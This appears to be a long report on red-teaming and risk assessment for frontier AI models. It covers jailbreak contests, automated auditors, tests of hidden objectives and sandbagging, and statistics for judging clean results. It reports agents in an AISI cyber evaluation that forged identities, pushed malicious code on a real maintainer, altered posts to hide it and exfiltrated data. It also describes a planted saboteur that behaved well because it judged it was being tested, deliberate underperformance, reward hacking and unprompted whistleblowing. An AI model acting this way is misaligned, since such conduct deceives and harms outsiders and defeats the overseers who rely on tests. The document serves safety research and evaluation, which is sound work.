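Agents produce far more text than people can read. After its own incident in July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) reviewed 122 test runs using automated scanning and manual expert analysis. In October, AISI introduced Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work, choose what to investigate and check their interpretation against the transcript. This last check matters because a summary written by another model may leave out a strange action that mattered.

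Red-teaming can also harm testers, who have to think like attackers and may spend days with disturbing material. Ahmad and colleagues recommend mental health support, fair pay and informed consent. They also warn that a written finding can be dangerous because it may show how to misuse the model. Access to the records should therefore be as restricted as access to the helpful-only model, and staff who only need to know that a problem exists should get a shorter version.

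### Sorting the findings

After a campaign, OpenAI first asks whether an existing policy covers each example. If none does, the company has to write a new policy or decide how it wants the model to behave. A developer concerned with severe harm also needs to decide what each finding means for its threat models.

| Type of finding | Next step |
|---|---|
| The model has got further along a known route to harm than expected | Bring forward the intensive evaluation for that route |
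| There may be a route to harm that no threat model describes | Reproduce the finding, write a threat model and design an evaluation |
| A safeguard fails | Repair it, test it again and restrict the details |
| The model behaves oddly but nobody can connect this to a harm | Keep the record and look for the same behaviour in later models |
| Nobody can reproduce the finding | Keep the record, with the number of failed attempts |

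Some findings belong in several rows. In 2024, red-teamers testing GPT-4o's speech features found that the model sometimes unintentionally imitated the user's voice when answering. This was both a fraud risk and a product fault. OpenAI developed safeguards and an evaluation that detects when the model's voice departs from the approved one.

Early findings belong in the assessment even though they are often too uncertain to settle a release decision. In its April 2025 example, METR allowed exploratory evaluations to be less rigorous than others if the developer marked them as preliminary, documented their limits and followed them up with more rigorous tests. The developer could use an exploratory evaluation to delay a release while it investigated, but could not use such evaluations as the only basis for finding a risk acceptable. Setting the stricter standard for accepting a risk seems right.

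### Experts, public competitions and automated auditors

Public competitions use a crowd of red-teamers instead of a small team. Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming contests, held a large one in 2025 with the AI Security Institute and others. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules. More than 60,000 succeeded, or about one in 30.

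A crowd of this size tries many more approaches than a company could think of. But the organisers chose the scenarios and decided what counted as a violation, so the contest tested safeguards against known kinds of failure. A participant who discovered an unlisted danger would have won nothing for it. A developer could add a prize for the most surprising finding, although judges would have to read many entries. Competitions are also a poor fit for helpful-only models, because the organisers would be giving many strangers access to a model without safeguards.

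Automated auditors use one AI model to test another. Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool of this kind, in October 2025. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences, and an auditor model plays the user, makes up the results of any tools the tested model uses, and changes its approach as the conversation develops. A third model scores the transcripts so that people can read the most worrying ones first.

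Anthropic's first published results covered 14 models and 111 starting descriptions. Trying each description once on each model would take 1,554 conversations, or about 518 hours of a person's time at 20 minutes each. In some of these scenarios, models with access to a company's documents tried to report wrongdoing to outsiders. Anthropic then varied the story. Models sometimes did this even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as releasing clean water into the sea, which a fixed test of whether a model reports crimes could easily have missed.

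The tool's breadth still depends on the people who write the starting descriptions. An auditor may also share the blind spots of the model it tests, particularly if the same company trained both. Because the auditor invents the scenario as it goes along, a capable model may notice that the situation isn't real.

| | Human experts | Public competition | Automated auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Limited by the team's size and fields | Many approaches, usually to targets the organisers chose | Many situations, starting from descriptions that people wrote |
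| Depth | High: an expert can follow a hunch for days and judge technical answers | Varies: a few participants go very deep | Moderate: long conversations, but weak judgement of whether specialist help would work |
| Cost | High for each hour | Prizes, a platform and judging, but little for each attempt | Low for each conversation, plus people's time to read the results |
| Best use | Dangerous capabilities and new routes to harm | Safeguards on a product that many people can safely use | Unexpected behaviour, and variations on something people have found |

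Human and automated red-teaming work best together. Ahmad and colleagues describe people writing the first prompts and an automated system producing many more. It also makes sense to have an automated auditor search widely first and experts then examine the strangest transcripts. If a developer can use only one method for dangerous capabilities, it should choose the experts, because an automated auditor can produce thousands of technical answers in a day, but someone with expertise still has to judge which of them would work.

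### Two findings that fixed tests had missed

The May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes how Anthropic explored the behaviour of early versions of the model and found that they would often carry out clearly harmful requests if the standing instructions from the business using the model told them to. Anthropic already had tests of harmful behaviour, including some with long conversations, but these mostly didn't include standing instructions that encouraged harm. Anthropic trained the model further, reported that this had largely fixed the problem, and planned better test coverage.

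The existing tests varied what the user asked but mostly left out the type of instruction that caused the failure, so more questions of the same kind would not have helped. Exploration helped here because testers could change parts of the situation that the test designers had held constant.

The second case began as an ordinary cyber evaluation. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) ran seven models 122 times on two cyber ranges, one old and one new. It gave the agents open internet access and had the developers' cyber filters switched off, to measure the models' full capabilities. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes ten runs in which agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

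In the most serious sequence, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one of the maintainers to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

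A cyber range scores how far an agent gets with its task, and that score would not have revealed any of this. The institute found out because its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. By then the behaviour had been going on for about three days, since 25 July.

Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, which occurred in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in 44 runs. These percentages are a poor guide to how often the models would behave this way elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts and files. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent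 to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope, though some agents acted this way even with correct instructions.

This supports the case for open-ended red-teaming, although it wasn't strictly an example of it because the agents had a fixed task. The surprise came from giving capable agents a realistic environment and then looking at everything they did. Red-teamers can set up such conditions on purpose, with better containment.

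Anthropic and AISI both investigated further. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The two candidate explanations are better training and evaluation awareness. If newer models behave well only because they recognise the scenario as a test, anyone who reuses it will learn little from a good score about how the models would act in real use.

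### Turning a finding into a measurement

Most red-teaming stops too early to show how dangerous a finding is. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that exercises end once harmful content appears, before anyone learns whether a user could act on it. It also says that reports rarely compare the result with what a motivated person could achieve using ordinary tools such as web search.

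Suppose a red-teamer gives a helpful-only model a folder of scientific papers, and the model correctly explains why a laboratory step keeps failing. The model can't normally do this from memory, and the developer's biology screen doesn't give it any documents.

**Reproducing it.** Someone other than the finder repeats the attempt in new sessions, with the model's settings fixed. The original success is weak evidence, because the finder may have tried many times. Even if the true success rate were only 2%, someone who made 50 attempts would have a 64% chance of at least one success. If the model succeeds in nine out of 20 new sessions with the papers and one out of 20 without them, the ability is real and depends on the papers, although the success rate of 45% is still very uncertain (95% confidence interval 23% to 68%). Running an older model on the same task would show whether the ability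 is new.

Biologists should grade the answers blind, because they may read too much into an answer if they know it is part of an alarming finding about an AI model. The developer should mix the model's answers with answers from people and from an older model, put them all in the same format and remove the labels. It should also write the marking scheme before anyone sees the answers. At least two graders should mark each answer. If they often disagree, the success rate depends on who is marking.

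**Comparing it with what people can do without the model.** Vaccaro and colleagues recommend three conditions: people with ordinary tools, the model alone, and people with the model. Suppose the success rates are 10%, 45% and 40%. Their main measure, the uplift ratio, divides the result for people with the model by the result for people without it:

U = 40 / 10 = 4

A second measure, the synergy ratio, divides the result for people with the model by the better of the two separate results:

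S = 40 / 45 = 0.89

The model quadruples people's success rate, but people add nothing to what it can do alone, so an automated test of the model is a reasonable substitute for further trials. If people with the model had succeeded 70% of the time, U would be 7 and S about 1.6. An automated test would then understate the danger, because part of the ability would come from people and the model working together.

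The uplift ratio is unreliable when few people succeed without the model. If nobody does, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that the model has given people an entirely new capability. But if the true success rate without the model is 5%, there is a 36% chance that nobody in a group of 20 will succeed. Developers should therefore report the success rates with and without the model, and the number of people tested, alongside the ratio.

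Running a proper trial for every finding would be too expensive. Vaccaro and colleagues want a trial to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. Detecting a rise from 5% to 25% with that reliability takes about 80 people in each group, by a standard calculation. A developer can first ask two or three experts to solve the problem with a search engine. If they find the answer in an hour, the finding probably doesn't need a trial.

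Researchers can't have people carry out the most dangerous tasks in an experiment, so they use harmless substitutes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, as an example of a minimum standard, that results on a substitute should explain more than 25% of the variation in results on similar tasks. That threshold corresponds to a correlation of 0.5, which is useful for choosing between substitutes but is weak support for declaring a model safe.

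**Connecting it to a threat model.** Next, the developer works out where the step falls in a route to harm. If an attacker has to complete several independent steps, raising the chance of success at one of them from 10% to 40% makes success on the whole route four times as likely, while raising it from 80% to 100% makes success only 1.25 times as likely. The same technical ability can therefore matter a lot or very little, depending on how often people fail at that step without help. The real effect will be smaller if the people who used to fail there would also fail at a later step, as many novices probably would.

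In this example, the developer also has to add documents to its threat model, and may need to repeat other evaluations with them.

**Making it a standing test.** A single prompt makes a poor test, since a small change in the model could stop the prompt working without removing the ability. The developer needs many versions of the prompt, using different papers and laboratory problems, and an automatic grader that it has checked against the biologists' marks. The developer can then set an alarm level and add the test to the screen.

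OpenAI has done something similar for safeguards. When red-teamers found gaps in the safeguards of DALL-E 3, the company had GPT-4 generate many more prompts based on theirs and used another GPT-4 system to check whether the product refused or rewrote the requests correctly. OpenAI also followed up a finding about a capability. Red-teamers found that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, and Ahmad and colleagues report that this led OpenAI to study whether one model could encrypt or compress a message that another could then read.

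Zou and colleagues did this on a larger scale, selecting strong attacks from Gray Swan's contest to form a benchmark and trying them on 19 models. Nearly all the models broke their rules for most of the target behaviours within 10 to 100 attempts. Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others too, so such a collection is useful for testing a new model.

Developers will train their models to resist any such collection, so scores will improve even if people can still easily find new attacks. A developer should keep some of the variations from the staff who train the model, and regularly replace them with new findings. For a dangerous capability, it should also keep running the test on a helpful-only model.

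### Keeping the tests from doing harm

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had given its agents internet access to let them download tools and to match the access real attackers have. AISI had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models, but acknowledges that it didn't revisit the judgement quickly enough as models improved. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people or misuse the connection, because such instructions hadn't seemed necessary for models with alignment training. No system monitored the runs in real time.

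Within an hour of the alarm, staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines. The institute then worked with GitHub, which hosted the open-source project, to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had contacted. The institute also said it would ask METR for an independent review. The agents had used an internet connection that the evaluators gave them. They had not broken out of their isolated environment or attacked the institute's own systems, so a stronger barrier around those systems would have made no difference.

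AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. About two months later, on 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most evaluation activity, after work supported by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. It had introduced tighter controls on internet access, monitoring of evaluations as they run, and a review of how it designs evaluations and their environments. Evaluators must now justify internet access for each test instead of having it by default. AISI had also promised extra checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route.

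These controls make some tests less realistic. An agent that can reach only an approved list of websites might never have the chance to do something like this. A developer can recover part of the realism by simulating the outside world, with copies of websites and with staff or other models playing the people an agent might contact. But a capable model may recognize the simulation and behave better than it would in real use. For most open-ended work, the controls are worth this loss of realism. AISI says that in the July incident the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance.

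Open-ended red-teaming also makes monitoring harder. In a fixed test, an automatic monitor can block any action outside the task, but an exploratory session has no set task to compare actions with. The limits therefore have to be on effects: no messages to real people, no changes to systems outside the test, and no accounts or files left where another run could use them. Testers and agents can try anything within those limits. A human should approve any exception before the agent acts, and the person watching the session needs the authority to stop it without asking the team that wants the result.

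## How much it proves when red-teamers find nothing

If a team explores a new model for three weeks and reports no new route to severe harm, either the model has none or the team missed it. Bengio and colleagues warn that a lack of identified risks doesn't mean the risks are low, because red teams often miss flaws, particularly when they have little access or few resources. They add that the outcome can depend on who is on the team, its instructions, the number of rounds of attack and the model's tools. They also cite research that casts doubt on whether red-teaming results are reproducible.

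How much a clean result proves depends mainly on the red team's detection rate. Researchers have begun to measure detection rates, but the rates vary too much between experiments for a developer to assume that one of them applies to its own team.

### How instructions and graders change the result

The wording of a red team's instructions can matter nearly as much as which model it attacks. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) rewrote the instructions from five real exercises into 45 versions and gave each version to the same AI attacker, which made 22,500 attacks on five models in total. On average, changing the type of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the model under attack.

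More specific instructions sometimes made the attacks less successful. When the instructions named physical harm in general, 13.9% of attacks on the model GLM-5.2 succeeded. When they named loss of life or how to make the poison ricin, only about 5% succeeded, probably because the explicit wording triggered refusals. A team given only the more specific instructions would have judged the model much safer.

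These tests used an automated attacker to probe safeguards, and human experts looking for dangerous capabilities may respond differently to their instructions. Together, the features of the instructions and the choice of model explained only about a tenth of the variation in outcomes.

An automated auditor's findings also depend on the material researchers give it. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) used Petri to look for reward hacking, defined here as cheating on coding tasks that had no honest solution. When the auditor had a real codebase for inspiration, one model's average score for this behaviour fell from 4.8 to 1.3 on a scale of 1 to 10. When it instead had records of the tested model's past behaviour on a related benchmark, one score rose from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of that rise also appeared when the auditor saw only the benchmark's abstract. There was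 no consistent effect for two other kinds of behaviour. Still, someone who ran only the codebase version could easily have concluded that the model hardly ever cheats.

Even with a fixed set-up, one failed attempt proves little. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) describes 400 runs in which AI models attacked a system with known weaknesses. Depending on the attacking model, 25% to 85% of runs fully succeeded. At a 25% success rate, a single run fails three times out of four, and four independent runs all fail 32% of the time.

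Whether red-teamers find nothing also depends on what counts as a finding. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compares eight ways of grading the same model outputs for harmfulness, and in one comparison the choice of grader changed which model looked more robust. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that claims about which system is safer are often based on success rates that can't be meaningfully compared. A report of no findings is therefore hard to interpret unless readers know what the testers were asked to look for and what they would have counted as a finding.

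### Planting a flaw to see whether auditors find it

Researchers can measure a detection rate directly by training a flaw into a model, asking auditors who don't know what it is to investigate, and counting how many find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this with four human teams in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, using a model trained to keep an objective secret. Three teams found the objective, a rate of 75%, but with only four teams the 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 99%.

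People who know the answer can't repeat the exercise, so researchers turned to AI agents, which can start fresh each time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, gave an agent the same challenge. The agent solved it in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Four independent attempts at the 13% rate would include at least one success 43% of the time, so pooling many agents helped less than one might expect. Single agents tended to fixate on their early guesses, and a correct finding also has to be distinguished from the wrong ones. Anthropic had used this challenge while developing the agent, which may have inflated the results.

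Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test, *AuditBench*, from 56 models with 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It made ten guesses per attempt, and an attempt succeeded if any guess was right. The best tools used a second AI model to write many varied prompts. Tools that examine a model's internal activity helped with some models but did worse overall than the prompting tools.

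Two experiments with human auditors show that what they find depends heavily on whether a model hides its flaw. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work without training them to conceal it. One researcher, helped by an automated auditor, distinguished them from two harmless models within two hours. The automated reports alone exposed only one of the three, because averaging over thousands of conversations obscured the clearest evidence. The researcher found the other two by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

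*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* by Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied whether sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test, can be detected. One team trained two models to do badly on some tests unless a password was present, and added three harmless models with distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. After 160 person-hours, the other team had flagged all three harmless models and one sandbagger, and the only model it had cleared was the other sandbagger.

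| Experiment | Planted flaw | Auditors, access and effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Secret objective in one model | Four human teams | Three teams found it |
| Anthropic, same challenge | Same objective | AI agent with chat, training-data search and tools for examining the model's internals | 13% of single attempts, 42% with pooling |
| Anthropic, broad search | Ten behaviours | AI agent running hundreds of conversations, with human review | Seven of ten found |
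| Sheshadri and colleagues | 14 behaviours in 56 models | AI agent, with an output limit of 25,000 tokens (word fragments) per attempt | 35.5% with chat alone, 58.0% with the best tools |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Open sabotage in three of five models | One researcher with about 2,100 automated transcripts, two hours | All five models judged correctly |
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | Underperformance in two of five models | Team of three or four, 160 person-hours, no right to train the models | One of five judged correctly |
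| Taylor and colleagues, second phase | Same models | 80 more person-hours, with training allowed | Two of five judged correctly |

An average detection rate can hide large differences between flaws. When Sheshadri and colleagues' agent could only chat with the model, it found one planted behaviour, concerning animal welfare, in 60 of 64 attempts, but found excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64. When it could also read summaries of conversations from Petri, it found the deference 41 times but the animal welfare behaviour only 37 times. A developer that chose its tools by their average score could therefore pick ones that are worse at finding the flaw its model has.

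The way researchers plant a flaw also affects the detection rate. The best tool in AuditBench found more than 80% of the behaviours that models had learned from documents describing them, but it helped much less when models had learned from example conversations. *How to train your model organism* (2026), which planted biases in medical models, reports a correlation of 0.79 between how readily a model described its bias and how often an auditor with ordinary access found it. Models may never describe their real flaws, so detection rates from test models that readily describe planted ones are probably too high to apply to real flaws.

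These experiments mostly planted tendencies rather than abilities, and the one hidden ability could be measured with tests the auditors already had. None measured how often red-teamers discover a new route to a biological weapon. To get a more relevant discovery rate, a developer could train a harmless but unusual skill into a copy of its model and include that copy in a campaign without telling the testers. Several copies with different skills would be better than one, because flaws differ so much in how easy they are to find.

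### The chance that a problem remains

Once a developer has even a rough detection rate, it can calculate how far a clean result should change its mind. Let *p* be the chance, before testing, that the model has a certain kind of problem, and *d* the chance that the team finds the problem if it exists. If the team finds nothing, the chance that the problem is there anyway is:

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

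If 200 of 1,000 models have the problem, *p* is 20%. A team with a 75% detection rate finds the problem in 150 of them and misses it in 50. The other 800 models also get a clean result, so 50 of the 850 clean results are wrong, or about 6%. A team with a 30% detection rate misses the problem in 140 models, so 140 of its 940 clean results are wrong, or about 15%. A clean result from the weaker team therefore lowers the developer's estimate only from 20% to about 15%.

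The answer is only as accurate as its two inputs, *d* and *p*. If the developer took *d* from Marks and colleagues' four teams, the confidence interval of 19% to 99% would put the remaining chance of a problem anywhere from well under 1% to about 17%. The starting estimate, *p*, is often little more than a guess, and it greatly affects the answer. With *p* at 50% instead of 20%, a clean result from the weaker team would leave a 41% chance of a problem.

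The formula also assumes that the team raises no false alarms. Suppose the weaker team wrongly flags half of the sound models. Only 400 sound models then get a clean result, along with the 140 whose problem was missed. The chance that a cleared model has the problem rises from 15% to 26%. False alarms can make a clean result less reassuring, as well as taking up time. Taylor and colleagues' first phase was an extreme case, though they caution that one team and ten models across all their games were too few to estimate detection rates.

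### How rare a failure can be and still escape

Some failures happen only once in thousands of uses. If a model fails with probability *q* each time, the chance that *n* independent trials show no failure is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *q* gives a 95% upper confidence bound on *q* of about 3/*n*.

After 3,000 trials with no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%, which would mean 10,000 failures over 10 million similar uses. To lower that upper limit to one in a million, testers would need about three million trials with no failures, which is possible only with automation.

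The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the 3,000 attempts consist of 30 ideas with 100 rewordings each, and all the rewordings of an idea succeed or fail together. The developer then has only 30 independent trials, and the bound is about 10%. Grading errors also matter, because if the grader overlooks half of the successful attempts, the bound for 3,000 independent trials doubles to 0.2%.

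The bigger problem is that red-teamers don't choose inputs the way users do. They try harder than most customers to make the model fail, so the true failure rate in ordinary use may be well below the bound for the attacks they think of, but the calculation gives no bound for situations they never try. Multiplying a red team's 0.1% bound by the number of customers therefore doesn't give a valid forecast of failures.

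### Forecasting failures that testers have not yet seen

Developers can sometimes estimate the risk of a failure before it happens. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so someone with access to those probabilities can calculate how likely the model is to give a particular harmful answer, even one it has never given. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used such probabilities to predict how bad the worst query would be in a much larger set of queries.

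They first calculated the probability of the harmful answer for each test query. They then fitted a trend to the ten highest values. In their method, if *Q*(*n*) is the probability for the most dangerous query in *n*, its negative logarithm follows a power law:

−log Q(n) = C × n⁻ᵏ

*C* and *k* are constants estimated from the test queries. Suppose the most dangerous query in 100 works with probability 10⁻⁸, and the most dangerous in 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved from −8 to −4, and the power law predicts that it will halve again with every further tenfold increase in queries. The most dangerous query in 10,000 would then work one time in 100, and the most dangerous in 100,000 one time in ten. A developer that asked each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen none of them work.

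Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across their tests of this kind, the method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. A factor of ten is a wide margin of error for a release decision, but a forecast with that margin is much more informative than a count of zero failures.

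The method assumes that real queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, but attackers will change theirs once they learn what works. The experiments also covered sets of queries at most 1,000 times larger than the test set, while popular models receive billions of queries. Most importantly for open-ended red-teaming, the developer has to specify a behaviour before calculating its probability, so the method can show how common a known problem will become but can't reveal a kind that nobody has thought of.

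### Estimating what is still undiscovered

Even when red-teamers stop finding new kinds of problem, their earlier findings give some information about what they have missed. Dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of findings gives an estimate of the chance that the next finding will be of a new kind. For example, if a campaign produces 120 findings and 18 of them are the only ones of their kind, the estimated chance is 18/120, or 15%.

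This is because 18 of the 120 findings are the only ones of their kind, so a finding chosen at random has an 18 in 120 chance of being one that would have looked new if it had come last. *Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics* (2014) recounts that Alan Turing and Irving Good developed the estimate at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, and that Good published it in 1953.

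Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply it to software before release and show that the estimate errs on the safe side only on average. In one of their simulations, with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29% and the true chance of meeting an unseen defect averaged 28%. But the estimate was at least as high as the true figure in only 53% of samples, so the 15% from a single campaign isn't a reliable ceiling.

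Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas also require that the reports come from real users' encounters and include repeats. Red-teamers' reports don't meet this condition. If red-teamers record each kind of problem only once, every finding counts as new and the estimate is 100%. If they spend a week producing variations on one interesting finding, the repeats lower the estimate even though they have explored nothing else. The 15% also refers to future findings by the same sort of team, not to future uses of the model, and a new kind of problem may be trivial.

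With two teams, a developer can use the overlap between their findings. Software engineers borrowed this method from ecologists, who use it to estimate the size of animal populations. Suppose one team finds 20 problems and another finds 15, with 10 in common. The second team has found half of the first team's problems. If it also found half of all the problems there are, the total is about 30:

20 × 15 / 10 = 30

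Together the teams have found 25 of an estimated 30 problems, so about five would remain. This estimate is reliable only if the teams search independently and every problem is about equally easy to find. If the model also had 30 subtle problems that neither team could notice, the teams would find the same 25 and the estimate would still be 30, but the true total would be 60. Teams that share training, tools or instructions are likely to miss the same problems, and AI auditors built on the same model may overlap even more in what they miss.

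Teams with different strengths cause the opposite error. If biologists and security researchers had only two findings in common instead of ten, the estimate would jump to 150, perhaps only because they looked in different places. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026), a program that traced numbers to their sources caught all 49 inconsistent scientific reports but none of 25 fabrications whose numbers agreed with each other. An AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25. In a separate test on faulty data, an AI auditor and an automatic checker together missed 28 of 140 bad items. Different methods are worth combining because they find more, but their overlap gives a poor estimate of what is left.

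### When a model can tell that it is being tested

All these calculations assume that a model behaves in tests as it would in use. Suppose instead that it recognises 90% of 3,000 trials as tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 300 trials show how it normally behaves. If it doesn't fail in any of those either, the upper bound on its failure rate is 1%, ten times the 0.1% that the developer would calculate from all 3,000.

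Models do seem able to tell test prompts from ordinary ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could partly separate the two kinds of prompt using the internal activity of six models. Given one prompt of each kind, it would have given the test prompt the higher score more than 70% of the time. The models therefore represent the difference internally, but they may not act on it.

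The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes experiments in which strengthening or weakening a model's internal sense of being tested changed its safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. In other work, editing a model's written reasoning to add or remove remarks about being tested changed how often it acted covertly. In open-weight reasoning models, such edits had at most small effects on the answers. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), other research suggests that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities that vary independently.

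One of Treutlein and colleagues' planted saboteurs showed how a model could use the recognition that it is being tested. An employee in the test scenario pressed it to release an AI model without permission. It reasoned that this might be a test and that refusing could earn it trust for real sabotage later, and then it refused. Anyone who read only its final answer would have recorded good behaviour.

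Testers can check a model's reasoning for signs that it recognised a test only if the developer lets them read that reasoning. When Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models for the AI Security Institute, they could read the full reasoning of the three Anthropic models but not GPT-5's. A model can also recognise a test without writing anything about it, and asking it afterwards doesn't show whether it recognised the test while working.

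These doubts already affect real assessments. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and said that evaluation awareness might have weakened the results of Anthropic's alignment assessment. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, which gave it the impression that similar behaviour might remain undetected. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation, and this was probably more useful than a clean report that nobody could interpret.

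Taylor and colleagues found a partial remedy for deliberate underperformance. Training on a single correct example of a test task restored every sandbagging model's full performance on that task. It sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so a jump in the score didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. The method may also work less well on a model that underperforms to pursue its own goal, since the researchers had trained theirs to respond to a password.

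A developer that only wants to know how capable a model is can use this training without finding out whether the model was sandbagging. It suits screens and intensive evaluations, where experts can supply correct answers. But training on one kind of task didn't reliably restore performance on another, and red-teamers looking for an ability nobody has listed have no correct examples to train the model on.

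## Combining the results in one risk assessment

Shortly before a launch, a developer may have a capability screen that flagged the model, an expert panel that found the model unhelpful and a red-team finding that nobody has fully explained. The developer still has to decide whether the model needs stronger safeguards, and there is no agreed way to combine these results to do so. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists combining evidence from different sources among the field's unsolved problems. It also points out that capability tests measure what a model can do, which is only part of the risk it poses.

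A developer can avoid the worst mistakes by deciding, before the results come in, what each kind of result may do to the conclusion.

### What each result may change

| Result | What it may do | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Screen score below the alarm level | Clear the model until the next trigger point, for the threat models the screen covers | Cancel a positive intensive evaluation or a reproduced red-team finding |
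| Screen score above the alarm level | Require an intensive evaluation, or safeguards straight away | Prove that the model is over the threshold |
| Intensive evaluation | Place the model above or below the threshold, within a safety margin | Rule out a route to harm that it didn't test |
| Red-team finding | Raise concern, change the threat model or discredit another test | Prove that the model is over the threshold before anyone has measured the effect |
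| Red-teaming that finds nothing | Lower concern a little | Clear the model alone |

Red-teaming can't show that a model is safe, because its detection rate is usually unknown, but it can overturn a reassuring result from another test. If red-teamers get much better answers out of the model than the evaluators did, the evaluators' low score is no longer good evidence that the model lacks the capability.

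In METR's April 2025 example, preliminary results can't be the sole basis for accepting a risk. A developer could claim to comply by adding one weak but formal test to its preliminary results. A better check is whether the remaining evidence would still justify accepting the risk without the preliminary results.

Preliminary results can still delay a release, which is reasonable when a mistaken delay would last a few weeks and a mistaken release might be impossible to undo. But if any vague concern could block a release indefinitely, staff would soon stop reporting their concerns. The developer should set a limit in advance, such as 50 attempts to reproduce a finding. Fifty independent failures would put the true success rate below about 6%, and the finding could then stay on record without delaying the release.

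### A worked case

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is over the biology threshold. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be over it. The table shows how those 1,000 models would score on the tests, using invented error rates.

| Evidence so far | Models over the threshold | Models below it | Chance of being over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 100 | 900 | 10% |
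| The screen raises an alarm | 95 | 270 | 26% |
| The intensive evaluation is negative | 19 | 243 | 7% |
| Red-teamers find better elicitation, so the negative result counts for less | 47.5 | 243 | 16% |

In a group of 1,000 models with 100 over the threshold, the screen flags 95% of the dangerous models and 30% of the safe ones, so 95 of the 365 flagged models are dangerous. The intensive evaluation detects 80% of dangerous models and has a 10% false-alarm rate. When run on the flagged models, it therefore gives a negative result for 19 of the 95 dangerous ones and 243 of the 270 safe ones.

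Then red-teamers discover that the model gives much better laboratory advice if it first reads related papers and criticises its own draft. The evaluators hadn't tried this, and now think their evaluation would have caught only half of the dangerous models. It would therefore have missed 47.5 of the 95, so the estimate rises to 16%.

The developer now has more reason to worry than before it ran any tests, even though the red-teamers haven't shown that the model is dangerous. Even 16% may be too low, because the calculation lowers the evaluation's detection rate but leaves out the direct evidence that the model is more capable than anyone had thought.

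The next step is to repeat the evaluation with the better technique. If the repeated evaluation detects 80% of dangerous models, including all those the first version would have caught, another negative result brings the estimate back to about 7%. Treating the repeat as an independent test and multiplying again would give 4%.

Whether 7% is low enough depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose applying safeguards means a loss of five units but prevents all the harm, and a dangerous model without them would cause a loss of 50. The developer should then apply safeguards whenever the chance of danger is above 10%, so it could do without them at 7% but not at 16%. If the loss from a dangerous model would be 500 units, the limit falls to 1%, and none of these results would justify leaving the safeguards off. For a weapon that could kill thousands of people, the 1% limit seems much closer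 to the right one.

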